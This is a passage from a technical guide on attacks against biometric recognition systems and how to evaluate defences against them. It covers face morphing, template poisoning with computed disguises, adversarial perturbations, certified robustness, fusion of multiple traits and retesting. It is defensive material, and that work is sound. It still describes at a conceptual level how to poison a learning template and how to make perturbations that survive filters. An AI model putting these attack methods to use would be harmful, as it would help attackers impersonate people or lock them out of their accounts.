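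Single-image detectors examine only the suspect photograph, as a passport office must when somebody applies for the first time. They look for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or distortion around the iris and nostrils. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that nearly all of them missed more than 88% of morphs at a BSCER of 1%. By August 2025, NIST reported that the best detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs at the same BSCER if their developers had trained them on morphs made with the same software. The share could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software.

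Printing and scanning a photograph can also hide traces of morphing. In the 2020 test, one detector's miss rate rose by 49% (presumably percentage points) on scanned photographs, while most other detectors flagged nearly all of them, genuine or not. A passport office that accepts paper photographs therefore needs to know how detectors perform on scanned images.

Differential detectors compare the suspect photograph with a trusted one, such as a live capture at the border. They rely mainly on differences in identity between the two photographs rather than traces of blending, so unfamiliar morphing software affects them less. NIST reports that the best detect 72% to 90% of morphs. In May 2026 Mei Ngan, who runs the NIST test, cited one leading detector that caught about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs (a BSCER of 1%).

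Whether that is good enough depends on how rare morphs are. Suppose 10,000 travellers a day use a set of gates and one carries a morphed passport. This detector would flag about 100 honest travellers a day and catch the morph on roughly three days out of four, so only about one alarm in 140 would be correct. If the gates' matcher already rejected 1% of honest travellers, adding the detector would nearly double the number stopped. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background for now and investigating flagged cases later.

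*Face Re-morphing* (2026) proposes a differential method that blends the passport photograph with the live picture and measures how much the similarity changes. On the idealised sphere, the angle between the two original templates fully determines this change, so the method would add no information to the ordinary score. Any gain has to come from the way real images blend. Other researchers try to reconstruct the accomplice's face from the morph and the live picture, and NIST has added a test of this.

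An ordinary matcher can also help detect morphs. Ngan and Grother note that a morph usually scores lower than a genuine photograph of the same person but higher than a stranger's, although ageing, surgery or a poor image can have the same effect. Searching the whole passport database at renewal can provide stronger evidence. A genuine photograph should return one person with a very high score, while a morph may return two people with reduced scores.

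People are poor at detecting morphed photos. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them beforehand improved this result by only 10%, and other studies found that people who check faces for a living did no better. Selecting staff with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces seems to work better than training.

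### Taking the photograph at enrolment

A morph attack depends on the applicant supplying the image. If an official photographs the applicant in person and sends the picture straight to the issuing agency, the accomplice cannot substitute a blend, so the stored template comes from one face. This works against any morphing software, including software that no detector was trained on, which is why NIST considers keeping morphs out more effective than detecting them.

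Ngan and Grother trust unattended capture less. Someone could hold a tablet showing a morph up to a photo booth, so the booth needs PAD, and a phone app also needs protection against injection. Live enrolment also requires people to travel, though trained photographers at post offices or town halls can shorten the journey. Live enrolment doesn't address morphed passports already in circulation, or those from countries that still accept applicants' own photographs. A border authority can check the holders of these passports by comparing a fingerprint, if the passport holds one, because officials usually collect fingerprints in person.

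### Templates that learn

Supervised enrolment does not protect a template that changes afterwards. Some systems add accepted samples to the stored set to keep up with a new beard or an ageing face. An attacker who gets one crafted sample accepted may change what the system accepts next.

Suppose a system has a threshold of 0.4, which accepts angles up to 66 degrees, and the attacker's template is at right angles to the victim's. Wearing a computed disguise, the attacker produces a sample 60 degrees from the victim's template, toward their own. It scores 0.5, so the system accepts and stores it. The attacker's bare face is 30 degrees from that stored sample and scores 0.87 against it. If the system compares each new sample with the nearest stored one, one injection is enough for the attacker to be accepted without the disguise. If it averages the stored samples and began with ten of the victim's,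 the first injection moves the average by less than 5 degrees, and the attacker needs seven injections.

Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, tested this attack on three face recognition networks of the time. Their attacker knew the network and the update rule and had one picture of the victim, but did not know the stored template and could reach the system only through its camera. For the disguise, they digitally added coloured glasses to photographs. Each victim had enrolled with ten samples, and the system stored every sample it accepted. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the range over the three networks for 1,000 attacker-victim pairs.

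| How the system compares a new sample | After 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the nearest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a boundary learned from them (a one-class support vector machine) | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Giving recent samples more weight helps a system recognise a face as it ages, but it also raised the attacker's success rate. With averaging, the rate after three injections rose to between 55% and 86%.

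The victim would probably not have noticed the attack. False rejections of the victim and false acceptances of other people hardly changed, because the system kept the old samples alongside the new ones. An operator who monitors only the false match and false non-match rates would therefore miss this attack. In earlier attacks by Biggio and colleagues, the system discarded old samples and soon locked the victim out.

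When the attacker computed the glasses on a different network, success after ten injections fell to between 5% and 30%. Most failures occurred because the target never accepted a crafted sample. The thresholds were also loose, with equal error rates of 0.9% to 3.0%. A stricter threshold would force the attacker to start with samples that look more like the victim, so these success rates probably overstate the danger to a system that meets NIST's limit. The experiments also did not test the glasses on a person in front of a camera.

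### Detecting a drifting template

Lovisotto and colleagues propose checking the direction of each update. The system subtracts each new sample from the average of the stored ones and calculates the cosine similarity between consecutive differences. Differences caused by ordinary variation should point in many directions, while those caused by poisoned samples all point towards the attacker. The check detected more than 99% of attacks by the second injection, and the system could then delete the suspect samples.

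Its equal error rate was between 5% and 8% across all kinds of ordinary change, but rose to as much as 15% when the user wore glasses, because sunglasses also move every sample in the same direction. At a rate of 7.7%, a phone that updated its template daily would raise about 28 false alarms a year. That may be tolerable if the phone only skips the update, but not if it locks the user out.

The check also requires two poisoned samples to compare, but a system that uses the nearest stored sample may accept the attacker after just one. In the experiment, the poisoned samples directly followed one another. On a device in daily use, the owner's samples would fall between them, so a check on consecutive pairs might miss the pattern.

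Requiring a higher score for updating than for acceptance shortens each step, but geometry limits how much this helps. With an acceptance threshold of 0.4, the update threshold would have to exceed 0.917 to guarantee that no single stored sample could admit an attacker at right angles to the victim. Few genuine samples score that high, so the system would almost stop learning. Asking for a PIN before each update, as Windows Hello did when Lovisotto and colleagues wrote, avoids this trade-off because updates no longer depend on the face alone.

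## Choosing defences and testing them again

Supervised enrolment and a PIN protect the stored template, but an attacker can use a perturbed sample to interfere with the comparison. A supplier can retrain the network to resist such samples, or clean and screen incoming samples before the network processes them. The operator rarely has access to the network but decides which traits to combine, what device a user needs and what information the system reveals. Most of these measures take time or cause the system to reject some legitimate users, so a fair comparison is between complete systems at the same false match rate (FMR).

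### Training on perturbed images

In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attack has already altered. With w for the network's weights, a for a training image and ε for the perturbation budget, the goal is

min over w of the average over all a of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(w, a + δ) ].

The inner maximum is the largest error that any change δ within the budget can cause, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The search for this maximum usually uses PGD, so each training step takes several extra passes through the network.

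A verification system must also work for people who were not in the training set. One solution is to train the network to name the people in the set, then discard the naming layer and keep the templates. *StyleAT* compares templates directly instead, using a triplet loss:

loss = max(0, s(altered image, stranger) − s(altered image, same person) + μ).

Suppose an altered photograph scores 0.50 against another picture of the same person and 0.35 against the most similar stranger. With μ = 0.2, the loss is 0.05, and it falls to zero only when the gap between the scores reaches 0.2.

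In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared 15 ordinary face networks with nine defences, six of which used adversarial training with changes of up to 8 grey levels. For each network, they searched for the smallest change that reversed each decision. The table gives the range of the networks' median changes.

| | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on unaltered pairs | 98.2–99.7% | 85.0–91.3% |
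| Evasion, largest change to any value, grey levels | 1.1–1.8 | 9.8–10.6 |
| Impersonation, largest change to any value | 0.8–1.4 | 10.0–12.7 |
| Evasion, root mean square change | 0.5–0.9 | 1.4–2.4 |

Adversarial training made evasion about seven times harder by the measure used in training, but only about three times harder by the root mean square measure. The loss of accuracy is more serious than it looks, because these percentages apply at the threshold that suits each network best. If mated and non-mated scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a network that is right 91.3% of the time would reject about 84% of mated pairs at an FMR of one in 10,000, which is too many for any login system, while one that is right 99.5% of the time would reject about 8%.

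More recent work avoids most of this loss. *StyleAT* takes a trained network and continues training it on a mixture of clean images, images with faint noise, and images in which a generator has changed the apparent age, pose or lighting. For one network, RepVGG, this raised accuracy on unaltered mated pairs from 99.1% to 99.5%. Under white-box attacks with moderate edits, the share of pairs it still recognised rose from 69.4% to 84.7% on one data set and from 60.3% to 69.9% on another. Each training run took about four days on eight graphics processors, after roughly nine processor-days of preparation, but the resulting network runs no slower than the original.

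These gains were measured only for evasion, at an FMR of one in 100, and the network's resistance to impersonation remains untested. A threshold that meets NIST's limit would make evasion easier, so the network would probably recognise fewer altered pictures. Adversarial training can also fail against unfamiliar attacks. In *StyleAT*'s tests, networks trained earlier to resist patches and eyeglasses recognised up to 6 percentage points fewer of the edited faces than networks with no defence.

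### Cleaning the sample

Filtering images before they reach the network takes much less computation than retraining it. Blurring or compressing an image takes almost no time and removes fine detail, including much of a faint perturbation.

A 2025 competition allowed a rough comparison of the two approaches. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the entries on 264,000 attack images that the organisers had computed without access to the entries.

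| Entry | Equal error rate, unaltered | Equal error rate, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, then FaceNet | 4.1% | 25.9% | 30.8% |
| Learned image restoration, then a residual network | 12.9% | 34.4% | 35.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.2% | 49.6% | 52.5% |

The simplest defence, blur, won, but the ranking is weak evidence about the defences because the entries used different networks. The adversarially trained network barely worked even on clean pictures, and the published results do not include the winning network without blur. The winner's results for individual attacks are more useful. Gradient-based impersonation succeeded in as few as 6% of cases, while a grid of black lines drawn over the face caused evasion in 71%, and corrupting the most significant bit of the pixel values did so in 82%. Blur removes fine noise but not coarse patterns like these.

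How well cleaning with a diffusion model works depends just as much on the attack. *StyleAT* tested DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes both the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. Against one attack, it raised the share of recognised faces by up to 36.6 percentage points. Against another, which changes a face through an image generator's controls, it lowered the share by up to 6 points, probably because there was little noise to remove and the cleaning altered the face a little more.

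*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) tested removing perturbations from speech with three levels of knowledge about the attack, and found that removal weakened them at all three. The study also aims to restore the original speech, which earlier defences did not attempt.

Any filter also changes genuine samples, which can raise the false non-match rate (FNMR). Kilany and Mahfouz describe purification methods that clean only the images a detector has flagged, so most genuine images pass through unchanged. If the detector misses a perturbed image, that image is not cleaned and the defence fails.

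### Detecting perturbed samples

A detector of perturbed images, like presentation attack detection (PAD), has two error rates, the share of attacks it misses and the share of clean images it flags. In the 2025 competition, the best detector missed 0.19% of attack images and flagged 3.5% of clean ones. A second version from the same team, with a different threshold and length of training, missed 0.16% but flagged 17.0%. The second version caught three more attacks in every 10,000, but would have turned away about another one in seven rightful users.

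Even a 3.5% false-alarm rate would raise total false rejection to about 4.5% if the matcher has an FNMR of 1.1%, as in the earlier example with two normal distributions. If one upload in 10,000 is perturbed, the detector raises about 350 false alarms for every real attack. An operator could ask flagged users for a new picture instead of rejecting them, but this would also give attackers another attempt.

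Tremoço and colleagues also found that another team's detector was weaker against the grid of lines, an attack absent from the training data. The detector gave a random attack image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one 98.9% of the time overall, but only 77.3% of the time when the attack was the grid. *StyleAT* argues that a system that rejects every edited picture will turn away many honest users, because pictures may carry harmless edits such as a beauty filter.

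### When the attacker knows about the defence

The competition's attack images were made without knowledge of the defences, which is the easiest case for a defender. An attacker who knows that the system blurs each picture can include the blur in the calculation and find a perturbation that survives it. The attacker can also replace a step that involves rounding, such as JPEG compression, with a smooth approximation, and average over many draws of a random step. If the system has a detector, the image must stay below the detector's threshold as well as cross the match threshold.

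*StyleAT* shows how much this knowledge can matter. Under the strongest version of one attack, the undefended RepVGG network still recognised 38.0% of faces. The retrained network recognised 88.9% when the attacker computed the images on the undefended network, but only 50.0% when the attacker used the retrained network itself. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the attacker not using the retrained network.

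A stronger attack can also remove a defence's apparent benefit. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, JPEG compression raised the root mean square change needed for evasion to 1.36 grey levels under a standard iterative attack. A slower attack that directly minimises the size of the change needed 0.75 grey levels, which is within the range for undefended networks.

A tester should attack the complete chain of filter, detector and matcher, and count as successful attacks only images that get the wrong decision without being flagged. If a supplier reports results only for attacks computed on the unprotected network, the buyer can treat those results as an upper limit on the defence's benefit.

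### Networks that cannot stretch a change

A certified defence is guaranteed to withstand every change up to a stated size, whatever the attacker knows. One way to obtain this guarantee is to divide the margin by the network's Lipschitz constant L, as described earlier. Brau and colleagues note that L is unknown for most networks, so the designer has to build one whose L is known and then make the guarantees cover changes large enough to matter.

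L is often set to 1, so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. *LipSim* trains such a network to imitate an existing one, then refines it on human judgements of image similarity. With such a network, calculating a guarantee takes hardly longer than calculating the score.

Most such methods were designed for classifiers, which have a fixed list of names and a score for each. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, extended them to verification of people the network has never seen. The main idea follows from the geometry of the template. Let r be the length of the network's output before the software scales it to length one. If L = 1, a change of size d moves the end of this vector by at most d and so turns it by at most arcsin(d/r). The decision cannot reverse as long as this angle is smaller than the angular margin φ, so the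 certified radius is

r × sin φ (for φ up to 90 degrees).

The earlier pairs that scored 0.70 and 0.05 at a threshold of 0.30 had angular margins of 27.0 and 14.6 degrees. This gives radii of 0.45r for evasion and 0.25r for impersonation. With r = 1, these are 0.6 and 0.3 grey levels per value when spread over a crop of 112 by 112 pixels.

A longer output vector gives a larger certified radius, but ordinary face training compares only directions, so it does not reward length. Paik and colleagues found that this training produced very small certified radii and proposed a different method. The restriction on stretching also makes it harder for the network to separate similar-looking people, so a buyer should ask for the FNMR at a strict FMR as well as the radius.

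### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without restricting the network's design. The system makes many copies of the sample, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the ordinary decision on every copy, and takes the majority. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the certified radius as

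(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a lower confidence limit on the share of copies that give the most common answer, and p₂ is an upper limit for the runner-up. A verification decision has only two answers, so p₂ = 1 − p₁, and writing p for p₁ simplifies the radius to

σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

This is the formula used earlier to estimate the original network's distance to a flat boundary from its errors under noise. Here it gives a guarantee because a flat boundary is the worst case for the majority decision, but the guarantee applies only to that decision.

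With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58. Spread evenly over a 112 by 112 pixel colour crop, this radius is a change of 0.76 grey levels per value. This guarantee requires the system to recognise the person correctly in 99% of noisy copies of the image, where the noise has a standard deviation of about 64 grey levels.

Adding more copies helps only slowly. The table applies the confidence limit behind the rule of 3 to the best case, in which every copy gets the same answer.

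| Noisy copies | 95% lower limit on p | Certified radius, σ = 0.25 | Grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9705 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.99997 | 1.00 | 1.3 |

A thousand times as much computation only doubles the radius. Stronger noise would also increase it, but would hide more of the face. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which deals with voice recognition, found that smoothing works only if the underlying network tolerates the noise, and retrained its network to do so.

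### Certified results for faces and voices

*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applied smoothing to changes in a face's appearance, such as those an image generator can make, instead of pixel changes. Three face networks resisted the paper's attacks well, but the share of faces with a guarantee was "remarkably low" for changes that preserved the person's identity. This low share does not prove the paper's conclusion that stronger attacks could fool the networks, since it may only mean that the proof is weak.

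In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues averaged the templates of up to 100,000 noisy copies of each voice recording. With noise of σ = 0.01, this smoothing raised the equal error rate of the ECAPA network from 0.34% to 0.89%. The computation took about 120 seconds for ECAPA and 30 seconds for a second network, far too long for a login.

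Their guarantee also covers only tiny perturbations. Even in an ideal case, where the recording's template equals the enrolled one and the next speaker's template is at right angles to it, the formula gives a radius of about 0.0105. In a three-second clip at an ordinary level (a root mean square amplitude of 0.1), the speech would have about 4 million times the power of a perturbation that size. Changing every value in the clip by 0.01, the limit in the loudspeaker experiments described earlier, produces a perturbation with an L2 norm about 200 times larger than that radius.

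Korzh and colleagues certify only speaker identification. Their proof compares the distances to the two nearest enrolled speakers, so it does not apply to verification, where the system checks a single claimed identity. Smoothing the yes-or-no decision avoids this problem because the template and threshold are fixed. Every such guarantee still covers only one recording, so each new recording of the same person needs a separate guarantee.

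A certificate also applies only to the processing stage where the noise is added. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) found that processing the sound after adding the noise can change the size of the perturbation by orders of magnitude. Adding noise to extracted features may give a large certified radius that does not apply to the waveform. Similarly, a certificate based on adding noise to an aligned face crop does not cover changes to the uploaded photograph, which might shift the crop.

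Attackers can also use changes that aren't small. Kim and colleagues attacked the Lipschitz-limited face network with newly generated faces, which lie far outside any certified radius. The similarity scores from this network helped them more than those from adversarially trained networks. Certified defences are therefore useful for ruling out faint perturbations, but for now the certified changes are too small, or the computation too slow, for these defences to be a major factor in a purchase.

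### Combining traits

Whether a system using two traits is safe from an attacker who can fake only one depends on how the system combines the scores, although suppliers sometimes argue that such a system is safe.

Suppose a face matcher and an iris matcher each have the same two normal score distributions as the earlier system, with averages of 0 and 6, and that their errors are independent. An attacker has a perfect copy of the target's face but presents their own iris.

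| Rule | FMR | FNMR | Accepted with a copied face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris alone | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| Either trait matches | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 98% |
| Sum of the two scores | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 70% |
| Both match, each at 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 1% |
| Both match, each at 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 2.2% | 0.01% |

Adding the scores makes the system extremely accurate by ordinary measures, because a rightful user's total averages 12 and the threshold is only 5.26. But a copied face contributes 6 by itself, so the system accepts the attacker 70% of the time, about 7,000 times as often as it would using the iris alone. Tightening the FMR to one in a million only lowers the attacker's acceptance rate to 30%.

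Networks that learn how to combine inputs can also be attacked. Kilany and Mahfouz cite experiments in which systems combining a camera with other sensors remained vulnerable when the attacker perturbed only one input.

Requiring both traits to pass their own thresholds limits the damage, because a perfect copy of one trait cannot make up for a poor score on the other. Anyone whose iris or face the sensor cannot capture will fail, however, so failures to acquire add up. A less rigid rule calculates how likely the two scores are for a rightful user compared with an impostor, and includes impostors who have copied one trait. If a share c of impostors have a perfect copy of the face, the ratio can never exceed

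f_M(s_iris) / (c × f_N(s_iris)),

where f_M and f_N are again the heights of the mated and non-mated distributions. However high the face score is, the iris score still has to be convincing.

None of these rules helps if an attacker fakes both traits at once, for example with an injected video of somebody speaking. The tester should also check the supplier's assumption that only one trait can be faked. This means faking each trait alone and then both together, and reporting the acceptance rate for each case.

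### Limiting what an accepted sample can do

Some safeguards work even if the matcher accepts the attacker's sample. The most important is the rule, set out by Temoshok and colleagues, that US government logins may use biometrics only with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. Suppose a crafted face would match 40% of accounts. Without the rule, a remote attacker who tried it on 10,000 accounts would get into about 4,000. With the rule, an attacker who had stolen five users' phones would get into about two of those users' accounts.

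A user can also report a lost key, and the operator must then be able to disable it immediately, whereas the operator cannot replace a user's face. Methods for revoking biometric templates exist, but Temoshok and colleagues say that few are available.

The rule costs money for devices and replacements, and it does little against a relative who has access to the phone. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who registers a new device. If an operator lets people register one with a face alone, an attacker will use that route. Remote identity checks for new customers have the same weakness, because those customers have no registered device yet.

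Sensor authentication makes injection harder, but it may exclude users with older equipment, and an attacker can still wear a mask in front of a trusted camera. Temoshok and colleagues allow an agency that keeps templates centrally to restrict the use of those templates to particular sensors. They also require an explicit action, such as pressing a button, before a picture from a front-facing camera can count as consent to log in.

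Hiding scores removes the information that made the 100-query attack possible, without inconveniencing rightful users. It does not stop attacks that use perturbations computed on another network or images prepared to match many people. Attempt limits restrict those attacks, but an attacker can use up the attempts to lock out the owner. For authenticators in general, Temoshok and colleagues suggest reducing that risk with bot checks, longer delays and checks for unusual locations or timing.

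### The duty under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. Suppliers must also state in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which metrics they used.

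The article sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no defence, so suppliers with very different test results could meet it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, but that entry excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify a claimed identity. It therefore covers a police search of a watch list but not an ordinary face login.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so suppliers and operators need to check the date in the current consolidated text.

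### Retesting after a change

A defence can appear to work only because it changes the scale of the scores. In a hypothetical system, mated scores average 6, attack scores average 4.5 and non-mated scores average 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The supplier adds a filter that reduces every score by a fifth.

| | Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 3.719 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 78% |
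| With the filter, old threshold | 3.719 | 1 in 600,000 | 8.8% | 44% |
| With the filter, new threshold | 2.975 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 78% |

The filter gives no benefit once the tester restores the original FMR, although it seems to stop nearly half of the successful attacks at the old threshold. The operator could have achieved the same reduction without the filter by raising the threshold. *StyleAT* avoids this mistake by setting the threshold at a fixed FMR on clean pictures before comparing defences, although its FMR of one in 100 is too loose for a login.

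The same applies to any change in the network, face detector, image processing, camera or number of stored templates. A retest can follow these steps:

1. Record the exact version of every component, and run non-mated comparisons through the complete system. Set the threshold at the required FMR, then confirm it on people who were not used to set it, including each demographic group.
2. Measure the FNMR at that threshold with samples from the real site. Add failures to acquire and rightful users rejected by PAD or a perturbation detector.
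3. Run the saved attack images from the previous test. A fixed set such as RobFace, by Zhang and Sun, makes this quick, but the images may fail only because they were made for the old version.
4. Compute new attacks against the new version, with its filters and detectors included, and record the attack success rate separately for evasion and impersonation.
5. Present the physical artefacts again and measure the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) for each species. Test injection separately.
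6. Compare the old and new versions at the same FMR, using the same people and, for artefacts, the same copies.

Using the same attacks on both versions makes small differences easier to detect, because only the attacks whose outcome changed matter. Suppose that of 500 saved images, 30 that used to succeed now fail and 10 that used to fail now succeed. If the change had no real effect, about 20 of these 40 outcomes would change in each direction, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Since 30 is more than three standard deviations above 20, chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the newly computed attacks in step 4 succeed as often as before, the improvement applies only to attackers who have not adapted to the new version.
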